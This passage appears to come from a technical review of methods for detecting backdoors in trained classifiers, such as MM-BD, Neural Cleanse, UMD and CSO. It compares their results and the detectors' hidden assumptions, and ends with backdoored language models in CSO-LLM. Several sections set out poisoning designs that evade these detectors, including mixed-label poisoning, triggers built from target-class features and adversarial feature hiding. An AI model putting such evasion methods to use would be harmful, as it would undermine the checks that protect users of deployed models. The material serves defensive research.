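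Wang and colleagues' explanation is that the chessboard changes every pixel very slightly and affects many neurons moderately, instead of driving a few to extremes. These effects can still add up to a large margin. If each neuron adds its activation directly to the target logit, one neuron whose activation rises by 10 raises the logit as much as 100 neurons whose activations each rise by 0.1. Capping each activation just above its normal range would remove most of the first increase but little of the second.

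Measurements by Wang, Xiang and colleagues (2023), in *Improved Activation Clipping for Universal Backdoor Mitigation and Test-Time Detection*, support this account. The highest activations from triggered pictures were clearly above the clean level for BadNets but only slightly above it for the chessboard.

In a later paper, *Post-Training Overfitting Mitigation in DNN Classifiers* (2023), three of the same researchers, Wang, Miller and Kesidis, point out that MM-BD measures overfitting by the margin, while the original capping method penalises only the size of the limits. Their improved method chooses limits that reduce the maximum margin itself.

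With 50 clean pictures per class, this lowered the chessboard's average success rate to 26.19%, compared with 81.77% for the original capping. Results varied greatly between networks, with a standard deviation of 36 percentage points, so some backdoors probably survived almost intact. Still, the improvement suggests that the margin reflects something about the chessboard backdoor that the size of individual activations does not. ABS starts from individual neurons, so it tests a different assumption from MM-BD.

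### Results on other architectures

The original experiments used one main architecture for each image dataset, such as ResNet-18 for CIFAR-10. MM-BD performed much worse when Yu and colleagues tested it on a wider range of networks. It detected 35.1% of 1,350 backdoored networks and wrongly flagged 19.4% of 232 clean ones. Low poisoning rates do not explain the low detection rate, because most of the attacks altered 10% of the training data.

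A separate test used eight patch triggers that differed in size, position and colour. The table shows the percentage of backdoored networks that MM-BD detected and, after the slash, the percentage of clean networks it flagged.

| Architecture | CIFAR-10 | Traffic signs |
|---|---|---|
| EfficientNet | 87.5 / 15 | 42.5 / 20 |
| VGG16 | 18.8 / 40 | 85.0 / 15 |
| GoogleNet | 6.3 / 50 | 17.5 / 10 |
| ResNet-18 | 25.0 / 10 | 77.5 / 5 |
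| PreActResNet-18 | 46.9 / 20 | 95.0 / 35 |

No simple rule about architectures explains these results. MM-BD did best with EfficientNet on CIFAR-10 but did much worse with it on traffic signs, and the opposite was true for VGG16. With GoogleNet on CIFAR-10, MM-BD flagged clean networks far more often than backdoored ones.

*ArcGen* (2025), which introduces a competing detector, also found large differences between architectures. It reports the area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that a detector rates a random backdoored network as more suspicious than a random clean one, so guessing gives 0.5. For BadNets attacks on CIFAR-10, MM-BD scored about 0.94 with ResNet-18, 0.58 with MobileNetV2 and 0.45 with EfficientNetB0. With three vision transformers, a newer type of image classifier, MM-BD scored between 0.47 and 0.53 on ImageNet pictures. A badly chosen threshold cannot explain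 the low scores, because AUC does not depend on a threshold.

The two studies' results differ for individual architectures. ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 was one of MM-BD's best cases in *ArcGen* but a poor one in Yu and colleagues' study. The reverse was true of EfficientNet, although the studies used different versions of it. They also used different triggers, and may have differed in training details such as the learning rate, which could affect how strongly a network overfits. Both studies come from researchers with a rival method to promote. Even so, both found that MM-BD's performance on one architecture does not carry over to others, which the original experiments could not have revealed.

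Yu and colleagues also varied the poisoning rate. In the toy experiment, more poisoned examples had made the target's margin more extreme. On ResNet-34, detection improved from one of 16 networks at a rate of 1% to six of 16 at 10%. On ResNet-18, it fell from five to one. With so few networks, this may be chance, but the results don't show the steady increase the hypothesis predicts.

MM-BD flagged 19 of 20 clean networks on the larger ResNet-50, so one class's maximum margin can evidently stand out without any attack. Wang, Miller and Kesidis list over-training and class imbalance as ordinary causes of overfitting. The MM-BD paper also describes a false alarm produced deliberately by training a clean CIFAR-10 network with an extra reward for a large maximum margin on the class "truck". The network's accuracy was a normal 91.42%, and MM-BD reported a backdoor. The paper argues that no honest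 supplier would train a network this way, but the false alarms on ResNet-50 came from ordinary training.

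## The assumption that one class stands out from the rest

Neural Cleanse, PT-RED and MM-BD measure different things, but each produces one number per class or per pair of classes, and the defender reports a backdoor if one number is an outlier. Yang and colleagues describe this search for an outlier as the common feature of most detectors for trained networks.

The defender does not need a clean network for comparison, because the classes that the attacker did not target serve as the reference. There must be enough of these classes to establish what is normal. They must also be similar to one another in a clean network, or one will stand out even without an attack.

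### How MM-BD judges the largest margin

Suppose a network has K classes. Wang and colleagues set aside the largest of the K maximum margins, r_max, and, as in PT-RED's test, fit a gamma distribution to the rest. If H₀ is the cumulative distribution of the fitted curve, then H₀(r_max) is the share of clean classes that should have a margin below r_max. The p-value is

p = 1 − H₀(r_max)^(K−1),

and the defender reports a backdoor when p is below 0.05.

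If H₀(r_max) is 0.99, only one clean class in a hundred should reach that margin. But in a ten-class network, any of nine reference classes could reach it, so p is 1 − 0.99⁹, or about 0.086, and the defender raises no alarm. If H₀(r_max) is 0.999, p falls to about 0.009 and the defender reports a backdoor. With 200 classes, the same 0.999 gives a p of about 0.18, because a one-in-a-thousand margin is not surprising among 199 reference classes.

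Leaving out r_max, the largest margin, when fitting the distribution keeps a backdoor from widening the distribution it is tested against. But if an attacker plants two backdoors with different targets, the smaller of their two large margins stays in the sample and makes the larger one look less unusual. In a clean network, r_max is as ordinary as the other margins, so leaving it out makes the spread look narrower than it is and false alarms more likely.

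### False alarms with few classes

A threshold of 0.05 should produce false alarms in 5% of clean networks. Wang and colleagues measured the actual rates on CIFAR-10 at four thresholds.

| Threshold for p | Clean networks flagged | Backdoored networks detected |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 11.3% | 91.3% |
| 0.02 | 11.3% | 88.0% |
| 0.01 | 6.7% | 85.3% |
| 0.005 | 0% | 82.3% |

The lowest threshold, 0.005, removes every false alarm and lowers the detection rate by nine percentage points. However, the main comparison used only 30 clean CIFAR-10 networks, and a detector that wrongly flags 5% of clean networks on average would have about a one-in-five chance of flagging none of the 30. A defender also needs clean networks to find out that 0.005 is a suitable threshold, and MM-BD is meant for defenders who have none.

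Wang and colleagues attribute the excess false alarms to the small number of margins. With ten classes, a p-value of 0.05 corresponds to a margin that about one clean class in 176 would exceed. Nine values are too few to locate that point, so the defender depends on the assumed shape of the distribution and a rough estimate of its width.

Suppose, to take invented numbers, that clean margins average 50 with a standard deviation of 5, and the largest margin in a clean network is 60. A normal curve, used here because it is simpler to calculate than a gamma curve, gives a p-value of 0.19, so the network passes. But a standard deviation estimated from nine values is typically wrong by about a quarter. If the defender's estimate is 3.75 instead of 5, the p-value falls to 0.03 and the defender wrongly flags the network. With 199 values, the typical error would be about 5%.

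More classes should therefore help, and MM-BD raised no false alarms on CIFAR-100 or TinyImageNet in the original experiments. Yang and colleagues later found a different pattern when they ran each detector five times on ten clean networks per dataset, using a 40-class subset of TinyImageNet. The table shows the percentage of runs that ended in a false alarm.

| Detector | CIFAR-10 (10 classes) | Traffic signs (43 classes) | TinyImageNet subset (40 classes) |
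|---|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse | 28 | 38 | 90 |
| PT-RED | 38 | 58 | 0 |
| MM-BD | 14 | 24 | 22 |

MM-BD did worse on both datasets with more classes, and Neural Cleanse flagged almost every clean TinyImageNet network. The network architecture also differed between datasets, so the number of classes may not fully explain these results. Still, a larger reference group evidently does not help much if its members differ widely. Yang and colleagues point out that some classes are naturally easy to tell from all others and can have extreme values in a clean network. In a backdoored network, the value for such a class can also be close to that of the target class, making the target harder to detect as an outlier.

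### All-to-all attacks

An all-to-all attack leaves the defender with no unaffected class for comparison. All ten margins may be large without any being an outlier. Wang and colleagues accept that an outlier test cannot work here and ask whether the margins themselves still show evidence of the attack.

They trained ten CIFAR-10 networks in which each class was the target of one randomly chosen source class, with a separate patch for each pair. They then compared the margins of the target classes with those from ten clean networks. At false alarm rates between 0% and 25%, a single threshold would have caught 98.8% of the target classes on average. (They report this as an area of 0.2470 under the detection curve, where the maximum is 0.25.)

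The backdoors had therefore enlarged the margins, and only the comparison between classes had failed. A defender who uses this signal needs clean networks for a similar task to set the threshold. The right threshold also depends on how the supplier trained the network. A threshold set on ordinary networks might miss a backdoor in a network trained with differential privacy, because differential privacy shrinks all the margins.

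Another option is to compare pairs of classes. A ten-class network has 90 ordered pairs, and an all-to-all attack uses only ten of them, which leaves 80 for reference. *UMD* (Xiang, Xiong and Li, 2023) starts by searching for a small trigger for every pair. However, an ordinary outlier test on the trigger sizes flagged all ten of the paper's clean CIFAR-10 networks, because some clean pairs are easy to confuse and need only a small change.

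UMD therefore also measures whether a trigger found for one pair of classes works on another. Suppose the defender finds a trigger that makes the network label cats as dogs. The defender adds it to pictures of ships and counts how many the network labels as trucks. If the attacker used one trigger to send cats to dogs and ships to trucks, the recovered trigger should work on both pairs. The defender has no reason to expect a change that exploits an ordinary resemblance between cats and dogs to affect ships.

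The defender looks for a group of pairs whose triggers work well on one another but poorly on pairs outside the group. The defender finally checks whether the group's typical trigger is unusually small, using a median-deviation test like that of Neural Cleanse. Neural Cleanse always uses a threshold of 2, but this threshold rises with the number of reference pairs and is about 3.2 for 80 pairs.

The table shows the percentage of CIFAR-10 networks that each detector flagged in Xiang, Xiong and Li's experiments. Each attack figure is based on 20 networks.

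| Detector | Clean | All-to-one | All-to-all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse | 40 | 55 | 30 |
| PT-RED | 30 | 55 | 45 |
| UMD | 10 | 90 | 95 |

Neural Cleanse flagged a smaller share of all-to-all networks than of clean ones, so its alarms were no use for detecting these attacks. K-Arm detected every all-to-one attack but only 45% of the all-to-all ones, even though the researchers used labelled networks to choose its threshold.

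UMD depends on the affected pairs sharing a trigger. The networks in the MM-BD experiment had a different patch for each pair, so they would be a harder test for UMD. UMD also searches for triggers with the methods of PT-RED and Neural Cleanse, so like them it assumes that the trigger is a small additive change or patch.

### Networks with two classes

Many practical classifiers have only two classes, such as "disease" and "no disease". For these, MM-BD would set aside the larger margin and have one value left, which is not enough to estimate a distribution. The Neural Cleanse test also fails, because the median of two mask sizes lies halfway between them and both are the same distance from it. Each mask therefore has an anomaly index of 1/1.4826, or about 0.67, whatever its size, and neither can exceed the threshold of 2.

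Xiang, Miller and Kesidis (2022) judge each class separately in *Post-Training Detection of Backdoor Attacks for Two-Class and Multi-Attack Scenarios*. For each clean picture of one class, the defender searches for the smallest change that makes the network assign it to the other class. The defender then adds that change to other pictures of the same class and measures the share that also switch. The average of these shares is called the expected transferability (ET).

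In a clean network, the smallest change for one picture should rarely work on another. If the other class is a backdoor target, many pictures should share the trigger as an easy way to switch. The researchers report a backdoor when ET is above 1/2, and this threshold has a simple derivation. For two random pictures, let M be the probability that each one's change works on the other, and N the probability that neither does. In the remaining cases, only one of the two changes works, and by symmetry it is equally likely to be either. So

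ET = M + (1 − M − N)/2 = 1/2 + (M − N)/2.

ET is therefore above 1/2 exactly when M is greater than N. Whether clean networks stay below 1/2 depends on how their classes are arranged, so the equation alone does not prove that they do. Xiang, Miller and Kesidis tested 50 pairs of pictures in each of six clean networks. For most pairs, the smallest change that worked on both pictures was larger than the change either needed alone.

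Tests of the method used two-class problems drawn from six image datasets, with 20 clean pictures per class. It detected 136 of 145 networks with additive triggers and 103 of 105 with patches, and it identified all the target classes in each of them. A defender who does not know the trigger type would run both the additive and the patch search, which together flagged 14 of 145 clean networks. All 14 false alarms came from the patch search.

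The same threshold of 1/2 worked on larger problems with up to three backdoors at once. The highest ET over all classes was between 0.65 and 0.99 in nine backdoored networks, and at most 0.27 in three clean ones. Using a fixed threshold removes the need for reference classes, but the defender again has to assume a small trigger and choose its form.

### Unequal classes and large margins without an attack

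A network may overfit to a class simply because its training data contain many more examples of that class. Wang and colleagues suspect this caused some of MM-BD's false alarms on traffic signs, where the classes vary in size. They tested the idea by training clean networks on 1,000 CIFAR-10 pictures of each class except "truck", for which they used more. MM-BD tolerated moderate imbalance but reported a backdoor when the imbalance was severe. CIFAR-10 has 5,000 training pictures per class, so truck pictures outnumbered those of any other class by at most five to one.

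Poisoning can enlarge the target class, because the attacker adds relabelled pictures to it. To separate the effect of class size from that of the backdoor, the researchers trained a backdoored network on a dataset with 4,000 pictures per class, including the poisoned ones. MM-BD still detected the backdoor, with a p-value of 2.7 × 10⁻⁷. Although class imbalance can cause a false alarm, a backdoor can produce a large margin without it.

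The clean network deliberately trained to have a large margin on "truck" produced a p-value of 1.2 × 10⁻¹¹, much smaller than that of the real backdoor in the balanced network. A tiny p-value is strong evidence that one class differs from the others, but it does not show why. A defender who reads it as the probability that the supplier is honest would be badly misled.

Wang and colleagues acknowledge that an insider might train a network this way to undermine the detector. Class imbalance can occur without such a motive, because honest suppliers often have more data for some classes than others. Suppliers can compensate by sampling the smaller classes more often during training, but a customer who receives only the network cannot check whether they did.

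### Natural backdoors

Tao and colleagues call natural trojans "natural backdoors" and define them by four conditions. The network must be accurate on clean data, and the trigger must cause it to predict a chosen class. The same transformation must work on most pictures, which excludes small changes tailored to one picture. A person must also still be able to recognise what each picture originally showed, which excludes replacing the picture.

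Tao and colleagues searched for natural backdoors in 56 downloaded, normally trained networks for images, text and computer code. They found at least one in each network and 315 in total. In an image classifier trained on ImageNet, a patch of about 22 by 22 pixels, or 0.9% of the picture, caused 93.82% of the 50,000 validation pictures to receive the target label. A planted patch they used for comparison covered 4.6%.

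The researchers searched 20 CIFAR-10 networks for natural versions of 11 known attacks. They limited each trigger to the size of its planted counterpart and reported the best result over five or six target classes. Natural patches succeeded on 88% of pictures on average, blended patterns on 86%, photo filters on 68% and input-aware triggers on 58%. Image warping like WaNet's succeeded on only 32%, which they do not count as a natural backdoor.

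Some of these results are less alarming than they seem. The highest average, 99.95%, was for composite triggers, which replace half of a picture with half of a picture from another class. Natural triggers are easier to find when the size limit is generous, as Liu, Shen and colleagues (2021) observed with ABS in *EX-RAY*. They let ABS search for triggers of up to 3,200 pixels in 552 clean networks from IARPA's detection programme that classified artificial traffic signs, and it wrongly flagged more than 400 of the networks. The planted triggers ranged from 85 to 3,200 pixels, so a smaller limit would have missed some of them.

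Similar classes are one cause. Two of the artificial signs were blue octagons that differed only in the small symbol at the centre, so a patch resembling one symbol could make the network classify one sign as the other. In an ImageNet network, a 25-by-25-pixel patch showing the eyes and beak of a junco, a small songbird, made the network label 78% of hummingbird pictures "junco".

The training data seem to matter more than the architecture. Tao and colleagues built triggers using three networks and tried them on others trained on the same dataset. Most still worked on more than 70% of pictures, although the success rate of one type fell to about half on three of the networks. So an attacker may not need access to the exact network, only to others trained on the same data.

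An outlier test raises an alarm when one class has a much smaller natural trigger than the rest. If every class has a small one, no class stands out and the network passes, although an attacker could exploit any of them. This may partly explain why Neural Cleanse, which also searches only for patches, found just 24 of the natural backdoors in the downloaded networks, while the most successful existing scanner that Tao and colleagues tried found 65.

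### Whether flagging a natural backdoor is an error

Liu, Shen and colleagues treat such an alarm as a mistake. A supplier is not to blame when two kinds of bird look alike, and a user who knows about the resemblance can be careful with those two classes and keep using the network. Their method compares the features that distinguish the source class from the target with those that the recovered trigger changes. If the two sets largely overlap, it treats the trigger as natural.

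Adding this check to ABS removed 78% to 100% of its false alarms, but the share of backdoored networks that ABS missed rose by up to 30%. The check assumes that planted triggers use features unrelated to the difference between the two classes. An attacker could violate this assumption by making the trigger from features of the target class.

Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues showed in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (2023) that some assumption of this kind is unavoidable. They propose assuming that the backdoor is the strongest feature in the data, which lets them guarantee detection. *On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem* (2024) similarly concludes that, under very general assumptions, no detector can work against every attacker. Neither result rules out a detector that works against particular attacks, but both count against treating an outlier as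 proof of tampering.

Tao and colleagues take the opposite view from Liu, Shen and colleagues, because an attacker can exploit a natural backdoor just like a planted one. They compare it to a bug in ordinary software, which is dangerous whether or not a programmer put it there on purpose. An alarm about a natural backdoor is an error for someone deciding whether to trust a supplier, who needs to know where the trigger came from, but it is useful to someone deciding whether to put the network in a car, who needs to know whether a sticker can fool it.

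Planted and natural backdoors also call for different responses. Discarding a network removes a planted backdoor, but a replacement trained on the same data will probably have similar natural ones. Tao and colleagues had more success retraining a CIFAR-10 network on pictures carrying its natural patch triggers. This reduced the success rate of such patches from 94.99% to 26.93% and clean accuracy from 93.07% to 91.04%, but composite triggers still worked on every picture.

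## Triggers that are weak beside the target class's own features

An outlier test compares the target class's statistic with those of the other classes. Yang and colleagues point out that the target's statistic reflects both the trigger and the class's intrinsic features, which identify the class in ordinary pictures. The other classes' statistics reflect only intrinsic features. A clean class with very distinctive features can therefore have a statistic that matches the target's, and the target's can be too small to stand out if the attacker poisoned so few pictures that the trigger adds little.

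An attacker can poison fewer pictures with almost no loss in attack success. When Xu, Liu and colleagues varied the poisoning rate of BadNets between 1% and 50%, the attack success rate never fell below 98.69%, although the backdoor's features were far weaker at the lower rates.

Yang and colleagues therefore steer the detector's search away from each class's intrinsic features, so that what remains of the target class's statistic comes mostly from the trigger. They call this class subspace orthogonalization (CSO) and add it to existing detectors.

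### A linear example

In a linear classifier with three input features, each class's logit is w · x, where w is the class's weight vector. Logits can grow without limit as inputs get longer, so the defender searches only inputs of length 1. The largest logit a class can reach is then the length of w.

Suppose a clean class has the weights (5, 0, 0), because one natural feature identifies it very reliably. The target class has the weights (0, 3, 3), where the second feature is natural and the third is the trigger. The maximum logit is 5 for the clean class and √(3² + 3²), or about 4.24, for the target class. The defender therefore suspects the wrong class.

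If the search for each class cannot use that class's natural direction, the clean class loses the first feature and can reach only 0. The target loses the second feature but keeps the third, so it reaches 3. The method would still work if lighter poisoning had given the trigger a weight of only 1. The target's maximum would then be 3.16 without the restriction, far below the clean class's 5, but with the restriction it would be 1, compared with 0 for the clean class.

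Yang and colleagues prove a general version of this for linear classifiers, assuming that each clean class's weights are a positive combination of its own training examples. The usual multi-class perceptron can break this assumption, because it also subtracts a misclassified example from the weights of the class the classifier wrongly chose. If this left the clean class with the weights (5, −4, 0), that class could still reach 4 without its natural direction, and the defender would again suspect the wrong class.

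An exact restriction could also remove the trigger. CIFAR-10 has 5,000 training images per class but only 3,072 values per image, so one class could span every direction and leave none for the trigger. CSO instead uses a penalty, which it applies to features rather than pixels.

### Adding the penalty to existing detectors

The defender first learns a mask v_t for each class t, using the same formula as BTI-DBF but only clean images of that class. The mask therefore keeps the features that identify the class.

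Let A again be the feature extractor, here up to the last convolutional layer, and let z be an input that the detector is considering. The penalty is

C_t(z) = average of max(0, cos(A(z), v_t ⊙ A(x))) over clean pictures x of class t.

The cosine similarity, cos, is 1 when two feature vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are orthogonal. Taking the maximum with 0 means the search gains nothing by moving towards features opposite to those of the class. Without this step, detection of one-to-one BadNets attacks fell from 96% to 70%.

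For MM-BD, the defender now solves

maximise over z:  g_t(z) − max_{k≠t} g_k(z) − λC_t(z).

Yang and colleagues set λ to 400, so a similarity of 0.1 adds a penalty equal to 40 units of margin. The defender then looks for an outlier among the margins without the penalty.

For Neural Cleanse and PT-RED, which look for an unusually small change, the defender adds the penalty to the loss on the altered pictures. A clean class should then need a larger mask or perturbation, because the search can no longer make pictures resemble that class. The search can still use the trigger for the target class.

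Liu, Shen and colleagues had earlier compared triggers with class features to discard natural triggers, but only after a search had finished. Making the comparison during the search may let the optimiser find the planted trigger instead of a natural one.

The mask formula has no size penalty, so a mask could fill with ones, as BTI-DBF's did in the BAN experiments. This should matter less for CSO than for BTI-DBF, which depends on the features the mask leaves out. CSO uses the features the mask keeps, so with a mask of all ones it would compare z with all the features of the clean pictures.

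The CSO version of MM-BD loses one advantage of the original, because it needs clean pictures. The experiments used ten per class, and five worked almost as well, but with only one per class the detector raised false alarms in 30% of runs on clean networks. Mislabelling 30% of the clean pictures reduced detection of BadNets only from 96% to 90%.

### Detection at the lowest poisoning rates that work

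Yang and colleagues trained ten clean networks per dataset and ten backdoored networks per attack, and ran each detector five times on every network. They counted a detection only if the detector also identified the target class. Each percentage comes from 50 runs but only ten networks, so a network that a detector misses in all five runs lowers the detector's score by ten percentage points.

The poisoning rate for each attack was the lowest that gave a success rate of about 90%. On CIFAR-10, BadNets needed 0.1%, or 50 pictures, while WaNet needed 5%. The table shows the percentage of CIFAR-10 runs that ended in a false alarm or in a correct detection of a one-to-one attack, with poisoning rates in brackets.

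| Detector | False alarms | BadNets (0.1%) | Chessboard (0.2%) | One pixel (3%) | Blended (2%) | WaNet (5%) | IAD (3%) | Bpp (1%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UNICORN | 48 | 80 | 28 | 80 | 28 | 18 | 28 | 54 |
| BTI-DBF | 100 | 84 | 86 | 100 | 74 | 24 | 60 | 46 |
| Neural Cleanse | 28 | 94 | 70 | 78 | 60 | 0 | 28 | 0 |
| Neural Cleanse with CSO | 30 | 90 | 82 | 96 | 76 | 14 | 56 | 8 |
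| PT-RED | 38 | 10 | 100 | 100 | 90 | 10 | 40 | 0 |
| PT-RED with CSO | 28 | 12 | 100 | 100 | 98 | 10 | 60 | 12 |
| MM-BD | 14 | 66 | 32 | 68 | 52 | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| MM-BD with CSO | 4 | 96 | 78 | 100 | 84 | 20 | 48 | 36 |

CSO improved MM-BD the most. MM-BD detected more attacks of every kind and raised fewer false alarms, but it still missed four-fifths of the WaNet runs. The gains on all-to-one attacks were smaller because MM-BD already detected most of them. The exceptions were the clean-label attack by Turner and colleagues, where detection rose from 30% to 76%, and Bpp, where it rose from 0% to 36%.

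CSO does not reliably make up for a wrong assumption about the trigger's form. PT-RED searches for additive changes rather than patches. On CIFAR-10, the CSO penalty raised PT-RED's detection rate from 0% to 54% on all-to-one BadNets attacks, but only from 10% to 12% on one-to-one BadNets attacks. CSO also failed to reduce Neural Cleanse's false alarms on CIFAR-10, either because distinctive natural features did not cause them or because the penalty was too weak to suppress them. On the 40-class subset of TinyImageNet, CSO lowered Neural Cleanse's false alarm rate only from 90% to 72%.

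The best detector depended on the trigger. For all-to-one chessboard attacks on traffic signs, CSO raised MM-BD's detection rate from 10% to 48%, but Neural Cleanse with CSO detected every attack. The false alarm rate of MM-BD with CSO was 14% on traffic signs, 12% on TinyImageNet and lower on CIFAR-10.

Yang and colleagues blame the low poisoning rates they used for the poor results on WaNet, IAD, Bpp and the clean-label attack. When they poisoned 10% of the CIFAR-10 data, MM-BD with CSO detected between 88% and 100% of these attacks, and MM-BD alone detected between 66% and 98%. But this test included only all-to-one attacks, and the detector had already found 88% of the all-to-one WaNet backdoors at a 5% poisoning rate. The test therefore does not explain why one-to-one WaNet attacks were so much harder to detect.

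### Why BTI-DBF flagged every clean network

BTI-DBF's 100% false alarm rate comes partly from a threshold that Yang and colleagues added because Xu, Huang and colleagues had given the method no rule for clearing a network. With this threshold, the method flags a network with K classes if the most common label makes up more than 1/K of the generated pictures.

Almost any split of the generated pictures meets this condition, because the largest of K shares can never be below 1/K. Yang and colleagues gave BTI-DBF 250 clean pictures for each of the ten CIFAR-10 classes, so 251 of the 2,500 generated pictures with the same label were enough to raise an alarm, and a network could pass only if the pictures split exactly evenly. Yet on TinyImageNet, 68% of the runs on clean networks passed, possibly because of mask collapse, which can spread the generated pictures evenly over the classes.

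Under this rule, the detection rates in the table show only how often the most common label was the right target. For one-to-one BadNets attacks, it was right in 84% of runs, compared with the 10% expected from guessing.

Yang and colleagues also tried the strictest rule, which raises an alarm only if all the generated pictures receive the same label. It still flagged 60% of the runs on clean CIFAR-10 networks and every run on clean traffic-sign networks. In those runs the generator had found a change that pushed every picture into one class of a clean network, so no threshold on the share of pictures with the same label could have prevented the alarm. The decision rule therefore explains only part of the disagreement with Xu, Liu and colleagues, who found no false alarms for BTI-DBF on CIFAR-10. The strict rule also detected only 42% of one-to-one attacks that used BadNets and none that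 used WaNet, IAD or Bpp.

### Confining a trigger to its source class

Many of the one-to-one attacks in this comparison were not confined to one source class. The BadNets trigger also sent to the target 54% of triggered pictures from classes that were neither source nor target. Yang and colleagues use this share to measure collateral damage.

An attacker can weaken the trigger by also adding it to pictures of other classes and leaving their labels correct. If the only triggered pictures in the training data are cars labelled "truck", the network can learn that the trigger means "truck". Triggered pictures of horses labelled "horse" contradict that rule. To fit all the labels, the network has to learn that the trigger changes the label only when the picture shows a car.

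Yang and colleagues call this mixed-label poisoning and present it as new, but Tang, Wang and colleagues (2019) had already tested the idea on German traffic signs in *Demon in the Variant*. They first relabelled 200 triggered pictures from a single class and added no correctly labelled ones. The network then assigned 54.6% of triggered signs from all classes to the target.

They then relabelled 2% of the training data and added correctly labelled pictures with the trigger. When these pictures made up 0.1% of the data, the trigger redirected 12.1% of signs outside the source class. At 0.7%, it redirected only 4.7%. The attack still succeeded on more than 96% of signs from the source class.

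Tang and colleagues ran Neural Cleanse on 1,376 networks with such backdoors. It flagged the target class in 89 of them (6.5%) and flagged 5.4% of the classes that were not targets, so its flags barely distinguished target classes from the others.

Yang and colleagues added one correctly labelled picture for each relabelled one. The table gives percentages for ordinary dirty-label attacks on CIFAR-10 before the slash and for mixed-label attacks after it.

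| Trigger | Collateral damage | Neural Cleanse | PT-RED | MM-BD | MM-BD with CSO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 54.3 / 24.6 | 94 / 48 | 10 / 12 | 66 / 40 | 96 / 70 |
| Chessboard | 58.4 / 24.4 | 70 / 42 | 100 / 90 | 32 / 0 | 78 / 66 |
| One pixel | 36.4 / 4.3 | 78 / 10 | 100 / 84 | 68 / 20 | 100 / 94 |
| Blended patch | 41.8 / 6.5 | 60 / 48 | 90 / 78 | 52 / 12 | 84 / 78 |

Detection likely dropped because the trigger no longer has to override everything else in a picture. It works only in combination with the source class's features, so training makes the network less likely to overfit to the trigger alone. A shortage of poisoned data cannot explain the drop, because the mixed-label training sets contained twice as many triggered pictures. PT-RED lost relatively little on the three triggers it could detect, probably because it searches each pair of classes separately.

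Increasing the number of correctly labelled pictures made BadNets even harder to detect. When these pictures made up 0.3% of the data, three times the share of relabelled pictures, collateral damage fell to 11.8% and MM-BD with CSO detected the attack in only 46% of runs. The attack still succeeded on 88.85% of pictures from the source class.

Other variations also lowered detection. Using a single mask for all classes instead of separate masks reduced detection of mixed-label BadNets from 70% to 36%, slightly below the rate for MM-BD without any penalty. On a VGG16 network and a vision transformer, MM-BD with CSO detected 36% and 20% of these attacks, respectively, and MM-BD alone detected none.

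Confinement may also explain some of the weak detection results on ordinary one-to-one attacks. MM-BD with CSO detected WaNet and Bpp least often, and these attacks caused collateral damage of only 3.6% and 2.5%, even without mixed labels. But confinement can't be the only reason, because MM-BD with CSO detected 94% of mixed-label one-pixel attacks, whose collateral damage was almost as low.

### How closely triggered pictures resemble the target class

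CSO works only if the penalty suppresses intrinsic features more than it suppresses the trigger. To test this, Yang and colleagues measured how closely the features of other pictures matched the target class's intrinsic features, using the same rectified cosine similarity as the penalty. The table gives their results for the last convolutional layer, along with the detection rate of MM-BD with CSO on all-to-one attacks.

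| Attack | Source pictures without trigger | Source pictures with trigger | Clean target pictures | Detected (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 0.39 | 0.32 | 0.56 | 92 |
| Chessboard | 0.31 | 0.29 | 0.50 | 100 |
| One pixel | 0.29 | 0.27 | 0.71 | 100 |
| Blended patch | 0.28 | 0.21 | 0.52 | 100 |
| WaNet | 0.34 | 0.33 | 0.61 | 88 |
| IAD | 0.24 | 0.58 | 0.74 | 84 |
| Clean-label | 0.29 | 0.22 | 0.77 | 76 |
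| Bpp | 0.26 | 0.63 | 0.73 | 36 |

In six of the eight attacks, the network gave pictures with the trigger the target label even though their features were no more like those of the target class than the features of ordinary pictures from other classes were. This supports the assumption behind CSO for these attacks, although features with similarities between 0.21 and 0.33 are not strictly orthogonal.

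The IAD and Bpp triggers, by contrast, more than doubled the similarity, and pictures with the Bpp trigger came close to real pictures of the target class. The penalty should therefore suppress much of these triggers' effect along with the intrinsic features. Yang and colleagues' conclusion that triggers in general correlate only weakly with intrinsic features is too broad, because it does not fit these two attacks.

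Bpp was also the hardest all-to-one attack for MM-BD with CSO to detect. But similarity predicts detection poorly. The detector found more of the IAD backdoors, which had a similarity of 0.58, than of the clean-label backdoors, which had a similarity of 0.22.

The measurements also depended on the layer. For BadNets, the similarity between triggered pictures and the target class was 0.38 at the fifth layer, close to the 0.46 among target pictures, but the gap was much wider at the last layer. Moving the penalty from the last layer to the ninth lowered detection of one-to-one BadNets from 96% to 74%.

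### Triggers made from the target class's own content

An attacker who knows about CSO could try to make the trigger's features resemble those of the target class. Yang and colleagues first tried Adaptive-Blend, an existing attack that reduces the separation between poisoned and clean features. MM-BD with CSO detected it in 98% of runs.

They also designed an attack against CSO, with "dog" as the target class and a 16-by-16-pixel dog's face as the source of the trigger. For each poisoned picture, they cut a random 8-by-8 square from the face and blended it into a picture of another class. One picture might contain an ear and another might contain part of the nose, so together the poisoned pictures covered the whole face.

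The blend ratio controlled how visible the square was. At a ratio of 0.2, the similarity between triggered pictures and the target class was 0.40, and the attack succeeded on 88.33% of pictures. At 0.8, the similarity was 0.64, almost the same as the 0.67 among real dog pictures, and the attack succeeded every time. MM-BD with CSO detected every attack up to a ratio of 0.5 and 90% of attacks at 0.8.

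This result is surprisingly good, because the detector had found only 36% of Bpp backdoors at about the same similarity. The poisoning rate could explain the difference, since Bpp used only 1%. Or a network trained to classify a cat with a dog's ear as a dog may have to respond to the ear far more strongly than usual, which would keep the margin large despite the penalty. The test covered only one target class, and Yang and colleagues did not run MM-BD without CSO on it, so it doesn't show how much the penalty contributed.

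CSO did less well when the attacker trained the network itself to hide the backdoor. In one such attack, the attacker trains the classifier together with a second network that tries to tell clean features from triggered ones, until the second network can no longer tell them apart. MM-BD detected none of these backdoors, and CSO raised the detection rate only to 40%.

A clearer limit appeared in a later test on text. Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *CSO-LLM*, adapted the penalty to language models that classify text as positive or negative. They made "positive" the target class, used positive words as triggers, and trained ten models for each trigger. When the trigger was "magnificent", one version of their detector found all ten backdoors and a faster version found eight. Both versions missed all ten when the trigger was "fabulous magnificent", although the attack succeeded every time.

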